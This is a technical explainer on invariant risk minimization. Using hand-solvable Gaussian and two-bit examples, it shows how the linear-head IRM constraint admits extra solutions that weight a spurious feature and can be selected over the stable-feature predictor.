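# Why invariant risk minimization can select non-invariant predictors: the feasible set in two-feature problems

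## Background: environments, the IRM objective and three meanings of "invariant"

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains a predictor on data from several sources, with the aim that it also works on sources absent from training. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed the method to keep predictors from relying on shortcuts. The paper's example is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. In its training photographs, most cows stand on green pasture and most camels stand in desert, so the classifier can score well using only the colour of the ground, but it then misclassifies a cow on a beach.

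Now suppose the photographs come from two countries, and 80% of the cows in one and 90% in the other are photographed against pasture. The link between cows and green backgrounds differs between the countries, while the link between cows and their shape does not. People commonly pool all the photographs, which loses that difference. IRM keeps the two countries' photographs separate so that it can use the difference.

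In this literature, an environment is one source of training or test data, with its own joint distribution of inputs and label. An input feature is stable if its relation to the label is the same in every environment, and spurious if that relation changes between environments.

In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's inventors, states the principle as "Frame your question so its answer matches across situations", and concedes that the evidence for IRM over ordinary training was limited. Part of the difficulty is that "invariant" refers to several different conditions, and the version of IRM people can train enforces a weaker condition than the version they would like to train. A problem with two features is enough to show that these conditions differ, and all of its algebra can be done by hand.

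### A regression with one stable and one spurious feature

Arjovsky and colleagues introduce the method with a regression problem. In environment e, three equations generate the data:

X1 = Gaussian noise with variance σ_e²

Y = X1 + Gaussian noise with variance σ_e²

X2 = Y + Gaussian noise with variance 1

The three noise terms are independent. X1 causes the label Y, which causes X2. The two training environments differ only in σ_e², which is 10 in one and 20 in the other.

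Least-squares weights depend only on variances and covariances. If we drop the subscript, X1 has variance σ², Y has 2σ² and X2 has 2σ² + 1. X1 has covariance σ² with both Y and X2, and X2 has covariance 2σ² with Y. Regressing Y on X1 alone gives the weight σ²/σ² = 1. Regressing on X2 alone gives 2σ²/(2σ² + 1). Regressing on both gives weights a1 and a2 that satisfy a1 + a2 = 1 and σ²·a1 + (2σ² + 1)·a2 = 2σ², so a1 = 1/(σ² + 1) and a2 = σ²/(σ² + 1). The table also includes a possible test environment with σ² = 0.1.

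| Regression of Y on | Weights | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 | σ² = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 2σ²/(2σ² + 1) | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.167 |
| X1 and X2 | 1/(σ² + 1) and σ²/(σ² + 1) | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.909 and 0.091 |

Only the regression on X1 has the same weight in every environment. The weights in the other regressions change because X2 is Y plus noise with a fixed variance of 1. X2 is therefore nearly as good as the label itself when Y varies a lot, but mostly noise when Y varies little.

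The loss of a predictor f in environment e is half its expected squared error, L_e(f) = ½E_e[(f(X) − Y)²], where E_e is the average over environment e. The factor of ½ only simplifies the derivatives. The predictor f = X1 has loss σ²/2, which is 5 and 10 in the two training environments. The regression on both inputs, fitted separately in each environment, has loss σ²/(2(σ² + 1)), or about 0.45 and 0.48. Discarding the spurious feature therefore raises the training loss more than tenfold.

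The reason to accept it is what later environments might look like. Arjovsky and colleagues allow them to replace the equations for X1 and X2 with almost anything, and to change the noise in Y within a finite range. One of their cases sets X2 to the constant 10⁶. Any nonzero weight on X2 then produces a large error, and because the constant could be arbitrarily large, the worst-case loss is unbounded. The predictor f = X1 is the only one whose worst-case loss over all these environments is finite.

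Standard training does not find it. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) minimises the loss summed over the training environments, with no invariance test:

minimise Σ_e L_e(f) over f

In the example, summing the two environments' equations gives ERM weights of 0.0625 on X1 and 0.9375 on X2. ERM's training losses, 0.459 and 0.479, are close to the best possible. At σ² = 0.1, its loss is 0.44, compared with 0.05 for f = X1.

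Minimising the largest training loss instead of the sum also fails. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard regularity conditions, the solution is a stationary point of some weighted sum of the same losses, and for these two environments every such sum leads to a large weight on X2. Another common approach, from domain adaptation, is to look for a representation of the inputs that has the same distribution in every environment. This rules out X1 because its variance changes from 10 to 20, even though its relation to Y stays fixed.

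### Invariant causal prediction

The idea of searching for a fixed relation came from causal statistics. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the fact that the distribution of a variable Y given all its direct causes stays the same under interventions on other variables, provided that nobody intervenes on Y itself. This may stop being true if we leave out a direct cause or also condition on an effect of Y.

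Their procedure, invariant causal prediction, searches for sets of inputs with this property by testing, for every subset S of the inputs, whether the distribution of Y given the inputs in S is identical in all environments. Several subsets may pass, and nearly all will if the environments hardly differ, so the procedure returns only the inputs that appear in every passing subset. If each test has a false-rejection rate of at most α, the returned inputs all belong to the true set with probability at least 1 − α. The user does not need to know which variables the environments disturbed, or how.

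Invariance in this sense requires that Y can be written as g(X_S, ε) in every environment, with the same function g, the same distribution of the noise ε, and ε independent of X_S. Peters and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the whole conditional distribution of Y given X_S being the same in every environment.

This requirement is too strict for the regression example. Given X1, the label has mean X1 in both training environments, but its variance is 10 in one and 20 in the other, so the subset {X1} fails. The empty subset fails because the variance of Y is 20 in one environment and 40 in the other, and {X2} and {X1, X2} fail because their regression weights change. The procedure therefore rejects all four subsets and returns no inputs, which avoids a false discovery but leaves no predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues give this as a reason for a different method, since the noise level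 of Y changes in real problems but does not affect the best prediction. They also object that the number of subsets doubles with each added input, and that no subset of an image's pixels is "the shape of the cow".

IRM answers these objections by searching over learned representations of the input instead of subsets, and by comparing means instead of whole distributions. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) explains that invariant causal prediction tests whether Y is independent of the environment given the chosen inputs, and that the condition underlying IRM, equality of the conditional means, is strictly weaker. The two conditions are equivalent for a label with two values, because the mean of such a label determines its whole distribution. This is why Lopez-Paz can write IRM as full conditional independence when the loss is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. In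 a regression they differ, and X1 meets the condition on means but not the one on whole distributions.

### The two-level objective

IRM splits a predictor into two parts. A representation φ turns the input into some intermediate quantity, and a head w turns that quantity into a prediction, so that f(X) = w(φ(X)), written f = w∘φ. The objective of Arjovsky and colleagues is then:

minimise Σ_e L_e(w∘φ) over φ and w,

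subject to: in every training environment e, w minimises L_e(v∘φ) over all heads v

The top line is the ERM loss, and the constraint is the invariance test. A representation passes the test if a single head is best for every environment's data. The feasible set contains the predictors that satisfy the constraint on the training environments, and IRM picks the predictor in this set with the lowest total loss. When v may be any function, this is unrestricted IRM.

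With squared loss one can solve the inner problem. For each value z of the representation, the head has to choose one number, and the number with the smallest average squared distance to Y is the mean of Y among the inputs with φ(X) = z. The constraint therefore holds exactly when

E_e[Y | φ(X) = z] is the same in every environment e,

for each z that occurs in more than one of them. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, write out the proof and extend it to the logistic loss, whose best output is a function of the same mean. The proviso about z can matter when environments barely overlap, because a value of φ that occurs in only one environment puts no constraint on anything. Gaussian inputs cover the whole line, so the regression example escapes this difficulty.

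In that example, φ = X1 passes because the mean of Y given X1 = z is z in every environment. The representation φ = X2 fails because the mean of Y given X2 = z is 0.952z in one environment and 0.976z in the other. Keeping both features also fails. A constant representation discards all the information but still passes, since the mean of Y is zero in both environments, so the best head outputs zero in both. Arjovsky and colleagues note that regression on no features is invariant but useless.

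The objective is hard to optimize because testing one representation means solving a separate fitting problem, over all functions, in each environment. This test has to be repeated for each candidate in the search over representations, so nobody can train a neural network on the objective directly.

### Linear heads, a scalar multiplier and IRMv1

Arjovsky and colleagues avoided this problem by restricting the head. In linear-head IRM, the representation φ outputs d numbers and the head can only form a weighted sum of them. The objective and the constraint stay the same, except that "all heads" now means "all linear heads".

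The IRM objective needs a penalty that measures how far a given head is from the best one. The distance between the two heads is a poor choice because it can grow without limit near a solution. Take the representation (X1, c·X2) and the head (1, 0), which predicts from X1 alone. For small non-zero c, the best head in an environment undoes the scaling, so its second entry is σ²/((σ² + 1)c). This grows without limit as c approaches zero, although the head (1, 0) is already optimal at c = 0. Gradient-based training would therefore have to cross a region of very high penalty to reach c = 0. An alternative penalty measures how badly the head violates the equations that define the least-squares solution. In the same example, this penalty is c²σ⁴, or 100c² in the environment with σ² = 10, and it falls smoothly to zero as c approaches zero.

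If the head is trained, multiplying the representation by a small number γ and dividing the head by γ leaves the predictions unchanged but multiplies the penalty by γ². Training could therefore push the penalty toward zero without changing the predictor. The solution is to have φ output a single number, hold the head at the multiplier 1, and require that 1 be the best multiplier in every environment. The representation is then the whole predictor, φ = f.

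This scalar version gives a short condition. For a multiplier w,

L_e(w·f) = ½w²·E_e[f²] − w·E_e[fY] + ½E_e[Y²]

and the derivative in w is w·E_e[f²] − E_e[fY]. The expression is a parabola in w that opens upwards, or a flat line when f is zero, so w = 1 is a minimum exactly when the derivative there is zero. A predictor f is therefore in the feasible set of linear-head IRM if and only if

E_e[f²] = E_e[fY] for every training environment e

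Kamath and colleagues prove that testing a single multiplier admits the same predictors as testing a head with d weights, a result they trace to the 2019 paper. If a linear head is optimal, no multiple of it does better, because a multiple of a linear head is also a linear head, so the predictor passes the scalar test. Conversely, if f passes the scalar test, we can define a d-dimensional representation φ(x) = f(x)·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1. Every linear head on φ produces a multiple of f, and f itself is the best multiple, so f also passes the d-dimensional test.

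The equality concerns predictors, and a given predictor may come from several representations. The predictor X1 passes the test if it comes from X1 alone, but fails if it comes from the pair (X1, X2) with the head (1, 0), because another head on that pair would do better. The constraint requires only that some suitable representation exist, and the scalar test determines whether one does. Kamath and colleagues call this version IRM_S (S for scalar) and note that earlier work often used "IRM" for both this version and unrestricted IRM.

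The trainable method, IRMv1, replaces the exact constraint with a penalty of weight λ on the squared derivative. With half-squared loss it reads:

minimise Σ_e { L_e(f) + λ·(E_e[f²] − E_e[fY])² } over f

At λ = 0 this is ERM, and as λ grows without limit it approaches linear-head IRM.

In the regression example, the ERM predictor is 0.0625·X1 + 0.9375·X2, and its difference E_e[f²] − E_e[fY] is +0.293 at σ² = 10 and −0.293 at σ² = 20. The differences sum to zero because ERM minimises the summed loss, so no rescaling can lower it. Linear-head IRM requires each difference to be zero separately. The ERM predictor violates this condition only slightly when measured by its best multipliers, which are 0.985 and 1.008, even though nearly all of its weight is on the spurious feature. At σ² = 0.1 the best multiplier would be 0.18. Small discrepancies in training can therefore correspond to large ones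 in other environments, and λ has to be large enough for the penalty to outweigh the difference in training loss. The total training loss is 15 for f = X1 and 0.94 for the ERM predictor, so the IRMv1 objective is lower for the ERM predictor until λ passes about 82.

### Stable-only, calibrated and scale-optimal predictors

There are now three conditions on a predictor f that people might have in mind when they call it invariant:

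1. Stable-only: f uses the stable feature X1 and ignores X2.
2. Calibrated in every environment: E_e[Y | f] = f for every e. Among the inputs for which f predicts 3, the labels average 3, whichever environment the inputs come from.
3. Scale-optimal in every environment: no multiple of f has a lower loss than f in any environment, which is the condition E_e[f²] = E_e[fY].

Users want a stable-only predictor, specifically the stable-feature predictor, which is the best one that uses X1 alone. No method can impose this directly, because the data do not label which feature is stable. One can compute the other two conditions from training data.

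A predictor is feasible for unrestricted IRM exactly when it is calibrated in every environment. If w is the best head on φ in every environment, then w(φ) = E_e[Y | φ] for every e. Averaging both sides over the inputs that share a value of f = w(φ) gives f = E_e[Y | f], so f is calibrated. Conversely, if f is calibrated in every environment, it is feasible with φ = f and the identity as the head. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) builds a training method on this link and gives a medical example. A classifier assigns a group of patients a 0.9 probability of illness, but 85% of such patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. The difference suggests that the classifier relies on something specific to each hospital.

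They also cover a predictor whose outputs mean the same thing in every environment but have the wrong values, such as one that outputs 0.9 for a group of patients of whom 80% are ill in every hospital. A single relabelling of its outputs calibrates it in all environments without raising its squared error in any. Equality across environments and calibration across environments are therefore, for practical purposes, the same requirement.

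A calibrated predictor is always scale-optimal. To see this, group the inputs by the value of f. Within a group f is a constant and can come outside the average, so

E_e[fY] = E_e[f · E_e[Y | f]] = E_e[f · f] = E_e[f²]

Kamath and colleagues state this inclusion in terms of the two methods, as the feasible set of unrestricted IRM lying inside that of linear-head IRM. They argue that if no head improves on w, then no multiple of w does either.

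A scale-optimal predictor need not be calibrated. Calibration requires the average of Y − f to be zero within each group of inputs that share a prediction. Scale-optimality requires only that the average of f·(Y − f) be zero over all inputs, so errors in one group can cancel errors in another. In an invented example with two environments, f predicts 1 for half of the inputs and 2 for the other half in each environment, so E_e[f²] = ½(1 + 4) = 2.5. In environment A the labels average 0.6 where f predicts 1, and 2.2 where it predicts 2. In environment B they average 1.4 and 1.8. Then E_e[fY] is ½(0.6 + 4.4) = 2.5 in A and ½(1.4 + 3.6) = 2.5 in B, so f passes the scalar test exactly in both environments. But unrestricted IRM would reject f, because neither prediction matches the average label in either environment, and the average label where f predicts 1 differs between the two.

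Wald and colleagues illustrate the same gap with predictors that use two binary features, which symmetry reduces to two free parameters. The predictors that pass the scalar test in a single environment form a curve in the plane of these parameters, whereas the calibrated predictors are isolated points.

Scale-optimality and calibration are equivalent when the features and the label are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and f is linear. The mean of Y given f is then f multiplied by E_e[fY]/E_e[f²]. Scale-optimality sets this ratio to 1, which is calibration. The 2019 regression example therefore could not have revealed the difference between the two conditions for linear predictors. Allowing more flexible heads also would not rule out a linear predictor that passes the scalar test on such data.

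The stable-feature predictor, which is the one users want, satisfies both conditions as long as the mean of Y given X1 is the same in every environment, because it is then the best head on the representation X1 in each one. Using X1 alone is not enough to satisfy them. The predictor 2·X1 ignores the spurious feature but fails both conditions, since halving it lowers its loss in every environment. A predictor that uses X2 can also satisfy both conditions. With only one training environment, the full regression on X1 and X2 does so, because it is perfectly calibrated there and there is no other environment to compare. Adding environments shrinks the set of predictors that satisfy the conditions. Arjovsky and colleagues proved for linear models that enough environments leave only invariant predictors, if the environments are in general position, meaning that they differ in enough independent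 ways.

A predictor can be stable-only, calibrated and scale-optimal and still have a loss that varies between environments. The loss of f = X1 doubles from 5 to 10 between the training environments because the noise in Y doubles. Kamath and colleagues consider requiring the joint distribution of label and representation to be the same in every environment, which would also keep the loss constant. They judge this requirement too strict for general use, since no representation can satisfy it when the distribution of Y changes, as it does here.

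The zero predictor always satisfies the linear-head IRM constraint, because if f is zero everywhere, E_e[f²] and E_e[fY] are both zero in every environment. With a linear predictor and squared loss, each environment's constraint defines an ellipse in the plane of the two weights (an ellipsoid when there are more features), and every ellipse passes through the origin. The zero predictor is calibrated only if the label has mean zero in every environment. Otherwise, it is a second, very simple example of a predictor that is scale-optimal but not calibrated.

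Arjovsky and colleagues knew of this case and thought it harmless, because the zero predictor predicts badly and the loss in the objective would rule it out. More generally, they expected the loss to push the representation towards one for which the fixed head is optimal among all heads, linear or not. They left open whether minimizing the loss under the constraint could still select a non-invariant predictor. Kamath and colleagues found such a predictor in a problem with two binary features. It is an extra solution, meaning a member of the feasible set that gives the spurious feature non-zero weight, and it has a lower training loss than the stable-feature predictor.

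## Solving the constraint for one stable and one spurious feature

Kamath and colleagues based their counterexample on Colored MNIST, a test problem from the 2019 paper in which a classifier decides from a coloured image whether a handwritten digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). The digit's shape predicts the label equally well in every environment, but the reliability of its colour changes. The two-bit problem replaces the image with one bit for shape and one for colour, which leaves so few predictors that the constraint can be solved exactly.

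People still train with the scalar test that defines this feasible set. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), for example, applies IRMv1 to shortcuts in text classification.

### The two-bit problem

The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each feature is a copy of the label that sometimes has the wrong sign:

X1 = Y with probability 1 − α, and −Y with probability α

X2 = Y with probability 1 − β_e, and −Y with probability β_e

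The two errors are independent. X1 is the stable feature because α is the same in every environment, and X2 is the spurious feature because β_e changes.

Correlations are easier to work with than error rates. The correlation of X1 with the label is a = E[X1·Y] = (1 − α) − α = 1 − 2α, and likewise the correlation of X2 with the label is b_e = 1 − 2β_e. A correlation of 1 means the feature is a perfect copy of the label, 0 means it is pure noise, and a negative value means it matches the label less than half the time. The features also correlate with each other. Since Y² = 1, X1·X2 equals (X1·Y)·(X2·Y), and since the errors are independent, the average of this product in environment e is a·b_e.

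There are only four possible inputs, so a predictor is a list of four numbers. Reversing the signs of X1, X2 and Y together leaves the distribution in every environment unchanged. This makes it natural to start with odd predictors, the ones whose output changes sign when both inputs do. Two numbers, f(1, 1) and f(1, −1), determine an odd predictor, and every odd predictor has the form

f = w1·X1 + w2·X2

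where w1 is half the sum of those two numbers and w2 is half their difference. A linear formula therefore covers all the odd predictors, including any that a neural network could represent.

### Two ellipses and four solutions

A predictor is feasible for linear-head IRM if E_e[f²] = E_e[fY] in every training environment. Both features have a square of 1, so substituting f = w1·X1 + w2·X2 gives

w1² + w2² + 2·w1·w2·a·b_e = a·w1 + b_e·w2

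For given a and b_e, this is environment e's ellipse through the origin in the plane of the two weights. A line through the origin fixes the ratio of the weights, and the other point where it meets the ellipse is the best multiple for environment e. Two training environments give two ellipses, and the feasible predictors are the points that lie on both.

To find these points, take the equation for one environment and subtract the equation for the other. Every term without b_e cancels, which leaves

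2a·w1·w2·(b_1 − b_2) = w2·(b_1 − b_2)

The environments differ, so b_1 − b_2 is not zero and we can divide by it:

w2·(2a·w1 − 1) = 0

Either w2 = 0 or w1 = 1/(2a). If w2 = 0, the ellipse equation becomes w1² = a·w1, so w1 is 0 or a. If w1 = 1/(2a), the term 2·w1·w2·a·b_e on the left equals b_e·w2, which also appears on the right. These two terms cancel, and the rest of the equation is 1/(4a²) + w2² = ½. The full list is:

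| Predictor | w1 | w2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero predictor | 0 | 0 |
| Stable-feature predictor | a | 0 |
| Extra solution, positive | 1/(2a) | +√(2a² − 1)/(2a) |
| Extra solution, negative | 1/(2a) | −√(2a² − 1)/(2a) |

The extra solutions are real only if 2a² − 1 ≥ 0. When 2a² − 1 = 0, 1/(2a) equals a and both solutions coincide with the stable-feature predictor. Distinct extra solutions therefore exist if and only if a² > ½, which means α is below about 0.146 or above about 0.854. The upper range is the same case with the sign of X1 reversed, so we assume a > 0 from here on.

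The cutoff also has a geometric explanation. In an environment where X2 is pure noise, b_e is zero and the ellipse is a circle whose diameter runs from (0, 0) to (a, 0). By the algebra above, every other ellipse meets this circle where the circle crosses either the horizontal axis or the vertical line w1 = 1/(2a). The circle extends only as far as w1 = a, so the vertical line crosses it only if 1/(2a) is less than a.

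The extra solutions appear only when the stable feature agrees with the label more than about 85% of the time, although one might expect IRM to have more trouble when that feature is noisy. They split off from the stable-feature predictor as α falls below the cutoff, and their weight on X2 then grows in magnitude. At α = 0.14 the weights are 0.694 on X1 and ±0.133 on X2, and at α = 0.05 they are 0.556 and ±0.437.

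Since b_e appears in none of the four solutions, the feasible set is the same for any training environments that include at least two different values of β_e. A feasible predictor has E_e[f²] = E_e[fY], so its half-squared loss is ½(1 − E_e[fY]). This equals ½(1 − a²) for the stable-feature predictor and ¼ − ½·b_e·w2 for an extra solution, so only the extra solutions have losses that depend on the environment.

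### A case where the loss selects the extra solution

Kamath and colleagues' main example has α = 0.1 and two training environments with β = 0.2 and β = 0.25. Then a = 0.8, and b_e is 0.6 and 0.5. The stable feature is wrong 10% of the time and the spurious feature 20% or 25%, so the stable feature predicts better even in training. For each predictor, the table lists the weights and the outputs when the features agree and when they disagree. The other two inputs give the same outputs with opposite signs.

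| Predictor | w1 | w2 | f(1, 1) | f(1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.692 | 0.246 | 0.938 | 0.446 |
| Stable-feature predictor | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extra solution, positive | 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.956 | 0.294 |
| Extra solution, negative | 0.625 | −0.331 | 0.294 | 0.956 |
| Zero predictor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The next table gives the losses, including those in a test environment with β = 0.9, where X2 usually has the wrong sign.

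| Predictor | β = 0.2 | β = 0.25 | Training total | Test, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.150 | 0.161 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Stable-feature predictor | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.360 | 0.180 |
| Extra solution, positive | 0.151 | 0.167 | 0.318 | 0.382 |
| Extra solution, negative | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.682 | 0.118 |
| Zero predictor | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

ERM has the lowest training loss but is not feasible. Of the four feasible predictors, the positive extra solution has the lowest training loss, so linear-head IRM selects it. Its test loss is more than twice that of the stable-feature predictor and higher than ERM's. It does worse than ERM because it puts a weight of 0.331 on the spurious feature, compared with ERM's 0.246. In this example, the invariance constraint increases the predictor's reliance on the feature it was supposed to remove.

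The extra solution satisfies the constraint exactly, so its penalty is zero and its IRMv1 objective is 0.318 for every λ. The stable-feature predictor's objective is 0.360 for every λ, so no value of λ makes it preferable to the extra solution. In the Gaussian regression of the previous section, by contrast, a large enough λ made the stable-feature predictor preferable to ERM's.

*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument for a second pair of environments, with β = 0.11 and β = 0.4 and the same α = 0.1. These environments are much further apart than those of Kamath and colleagues, but the four feasible predictors are the same. The positive extra solution has losses of 0.121 and 0.217, so the stable-feature predictor has a lower loss in the second environment but a higher total loss, 0.360 against 0.338. In general, the average of b_e over the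 training environments determines which of these two predictors has the lower total loss.

The extra solutions in these examples distort the size of the predictions but not their sign. The two weights of an extra solution satisfy w1² + w2² = ½, and w1 = 1/(2a) is greater than ½ whenever the stable feature is imperfect, so w1 is larger than |w2|. The sign of f is therefore always the sign of X1. Classifying by sign alone gives an error rate of 10% in every environment for both the extra solution and the stable-feature predictor. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, point this out for a two-bit problem with the same α, and warn that accuracy alone can hide a failure of invariance.

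The difference is large for anyone who uses the predictions as degrees of confidence. At β = 0.9 the two features are equally informative but correlate with the label in opposite directions, so when both are +1 the average label is 0, yet the extra solution predicts 0.956. When X1 = 1 and X2 = −1, the average label is 0.976, but the extra solution predicts only 0.294.

The negative extra solution has the lowest test loss in the table because it treats X2 as evidence against the label, which is correct at β = 0.9. But X2 usually agrees with the label in training, so this predictor has a much higher training loss than the stable-feature predictor, and IRM does not select it.

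### A case where IRM works

The 2019 paper used noisier labels in Colored MNIST, with α = 0.25 and training environments at β = 0.1 and β = 0.2. Here a = 0.5 and a² = 0.25, which is below the cutoff. The vertical line is at w1 = 1 and the circle extends only to w1 = 0.5, so they never meet. The only odd predictors left are the zero predictor and the stable-feature predictor.

| Predictor | w1 | w2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 | Test, β = 0.9 |
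|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.291 | 0.598 | 0.167 | 0.269 | 0.985 |
| Stable-feature predictor | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Zero predictor | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Minimizing the loss rules out the zero predictor, as Arjovsky and colleagues expected, and IRM selects the stable-feature predictor. ERM fails badly at β = 0.9. It gives colour (X2) twice the weight of shape (X1), so it follows colour whenever the two disagree, and its predictions have the wrong sign as well as the wrong confidence.

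This problem is more favourable to IRM than the one with α = 0.1 in two ways. The spurious feature is the better predictor in training, so ERM relies on it heavily and IRM has more room to improve on it. The stable feature is also too noisy for extra solutions to exist, so solving this problem exactly does not reveal the failure at α = 0.1, even though the two problems differ only in their error rates.

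### More environments of the same kind

In the two-bit problem, adding any number of environments beyond the first two does not eliminate any solutions if the environments differ only in β_e. In general, a third environment can eliminate an unwanted solution, because each environment adds an equation in the same two weights, and three ellipses through the origin usually have no other point in common.

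Kamath and colleagues prove this from the way the distribution depends on β. An environment with error rate β is a mixture of two extreme ones. With probability 1 − β the spurious feature equals the label, and with probability β it equals the label's negative. For any fixed predictor f, the average of any quantity is therefore the same mixture of its averages in the two extremes:

E_β[f² − fY] = (1 − β)·A + β·B

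A is the average of f² − fY when X2 = Y, and B is the average of the same quantity when X2 = −Y. Neither depends on β, so the right-hand side is a straight line in β. If f satisfies the constraint in two environments with different values of β, this line is zero at two points, so it is zero everywhere and f satisfies the constraint in every environment.

For the extra solutions, where w1 = 1/(2a), E_e[f²] and E_e[fY] both equal ½ + b_e·w2 for every b_e. The two sides of the constraint therefore change by the same amount when the environment changes.

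The proof does not require f to be linear or odd, or the loss to be squared, because for any loss the derivative with respect to the multiplier is an average over the environment's distribution. These averages are exact, so the extra solutions remain even with unlimited data from every value of β. The proof does require α and the structure of the problem to stay fixed, so that environments differ only in β.

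The positive extra solution in the main example also satisfies the constraint in the test environment, β = 0.9, where E[f²] = E[fY] = 0.235, even though its loss there is 0.382. If we add this environment to the training set, the extra solution remains feasible, but its total loss rises to 0.700, against 0.540 for the stable-feature predictor, so IRM would no longer select it. Adding an environment can therefore change which feasible predictor has the lowest loss without changing which predictors are feasible.

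### Predictors that are not odd, and unrestricted heads

These four solutions are the only odd feasible predictors. Kamath and colleagues consider only odd predictors, as do Chen and colleagues, who cite the symmetry of the problem. Without this restriction, a predictor has four free numbers, one for each input. Because the constraint varies linearly with β, all the environments together impose only two equations on these numbers, so the feasible set of linear-head IRM also contains a continuum of other predictors.

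For example, take α = 0.1 again and let f be 0.9 at (1, 1), −0.9 at (−1, −1), 0.745 at (1, −1) and −0.255 at (−1, 1), where the last two values are rounded to three decimals. This predictor passes the scalar test for every β. Its training losses are 0.160 at β = 0.2 and 0.170 at β = 0.25, which are lower than the stable-feature predictor's but higher than the positive extra solution's. For these two environments, the positive extra solution has the lowest loss in the whole feasible set, so considering only odd predictors does not change the answer in the main example.

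Unrestricted IRM has a much smaller feasible set because it allows only predictors that are calibrated in every environment. Calibration fixes the output for each group of inputs that share a prediction, so a predictor is determined by how it groups the four inputs, and there are only 15 ways to group them.

Eleven of these have at least one input in a group of its own. They all fail, because the average label for a single input depends on the environment. At (1, 1), for instance, it is (a + b_e)/(1 + a·b_e), which rises with b_e unless X1 is a perfect copy of the label or of its negative. That leaves four groupings:

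- All four inputs together have an average label of 0, which gives the zero predictor.
- Grouping by whether X1 = X2 also gives an average label of 0 in both groups, and so again the zero predictor.
- Grouping by X2 fails because the average labels are ±b_e.
- Grouping by X1 gives average labels of ±a in every environment, and so the stable-feature predictor.

Unrestricted IRM therefore keeps only two of the four solutions, the zero predictor and the stable-feature predictor, and rules out every predictor that is not odd. The extra solutions fail because they give a different output for each input, and the average label at a given input differs between environments. In the main example, the positive extra solution predicts 0.956 at (1, 1), where the average label is 0.946 in one training environment and 0.929 in the other. At (1, −1) it predicts 0.294, and the averages are 0.385 and 0.5.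 Of the two remaining solutions, the loss selects the stable-feature predictor whenever X1 carries any information, so the failure in this problem comes entirely from restricting the head.

### Logistic loss

Classifiers are usually trained with the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−f·Y)), where a large positive f means high confidence that the label is +1. Kamath and colleagues analyze both this loss and squared loss, and extra solutions appear with both. The calculation is a little harder for logistic loss, but part of it still has an exact answer.

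Write u for f(1, 1), v for f(1, −1) and σ(t) for 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which converts an output t into the probability of the label +1. The constraint is again a straight line in β, so it is enough to impose it at β = 0 and β = 1:

(1 − α)·u·σ(−u) = α·v·σ(v)

(1 − α)·v·σ(−v) = α·u·σ(u)

If u and v are not zero, we can multiply the two equations and cancel u·v. Since σ(−t)/σ(t) = e^(−t), the result is

u + v = 2·ln((1 − α)/α)

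The weight on X1 is (u + v)/2 = ln((1 − α)/α), the same as in the stable-feature predictor. With logistic loss, an extra solution therefore keeps the stable feature's weight and adds some weight on X2. With squared loss, an extra solution also adds weight on X2, but it reduces the weight on X1 from a to 1/(2a).

With the logistic loss, an extra solution with non-zero weight on X2 exists when (1 − 2α)·ln((1 − α)/α) is greater than 2. If the stable feature is right more often than wrong, this condition holds when α is below about 0.083. The cutoff for squared loss is 0.146, so the stable feature has to be more reliable under the logistic loss for the extra solution to exist.

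At α = 0.05, the positive extra solution has weights of 2.94 on X1 and 2.04 on X2. It gives the label +1 a probability of 99.3% when both features are +1 and 71.2% when only X1 is +1. The stable-feature predictor gives 95% in both cases. With training environments at β = 0.2 and β = 0.25, the extra solution has losses of 0.169 and 0.195. Both are below the stable-feature predictor's 0.199, so IRM again selects the extra solution. At β = 0.9, the extra solution's loss rises to 0.522, compared with 0.342 for ERM and 0.199 for the stable-feature predictor.

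### The same solutions in a regression on angles

Huh and Baidya reach the same four solutions from a quite different-looking problem. In their shape-texture regression, the label and both inputs are angles. In the image version, the inputs are the orientations of a broad wave (the shape) and a fine wave (the texture). The shape angle equals the label with probability 0.75 in every environment and is otherwise uniformly random. The texture angle works the same way, but its probability of matching is 1 in one training environment, 0.8 in the other, and 0 in the test environment, where texture therefore carries no information about the label.

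Each angle is represented as a point on the unit circle in the complex plane, and the predictor is linear with real weights. The average product of an input with the label (taking the complex conjugate of one factor) is then the probability that the input matches the label. The average product of the two inputs is the product of their probabilities. These averages are the same as in the two-bit problem with a = 0.75 and b_e equal to 1 and 0.8, so each environment's constraint is the same ellipse as in that problem, and the same four formulas give the solutions.

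Since 0.75² = 0.5625 is just above ½, the extra solutions are fairly close to the stable-feature predictor, with weights of 0.667 on shape and ±0.236 on texture. Huh and Baidya note that one of them has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor. Their loss has no factor of ½, so the losses below are on twice the scale of the earlier ones.

| Predictor | Weight on shape | Weight on texture | Average training loss | Test loss |
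|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.262 | 0.723 | 0.153 | 1.199 |
| Stable-feature predictor | 0.75 | 0 | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| Extra solution, positive | 0.667 | 0.236 | 0.288 | 0.500 |
| Zero predictor | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

IRM again selects the wrong predictor, but this extra solution's test loss is only somewhat higher than the stable-feature predictor's and less than half of ERM's. Texture is nearly a copy of the label in training, so ERM gives it three times the weight that the extra solution does. In the two-bit example with α = 0.1, the spurious feature was weaker than the stable one, and ERM gave it less weight than the extra solution did. Whether IRM does worse than ERM when it fails therefore depends on how strong the spurious feature is in the training data and how it behaves in the test environment.

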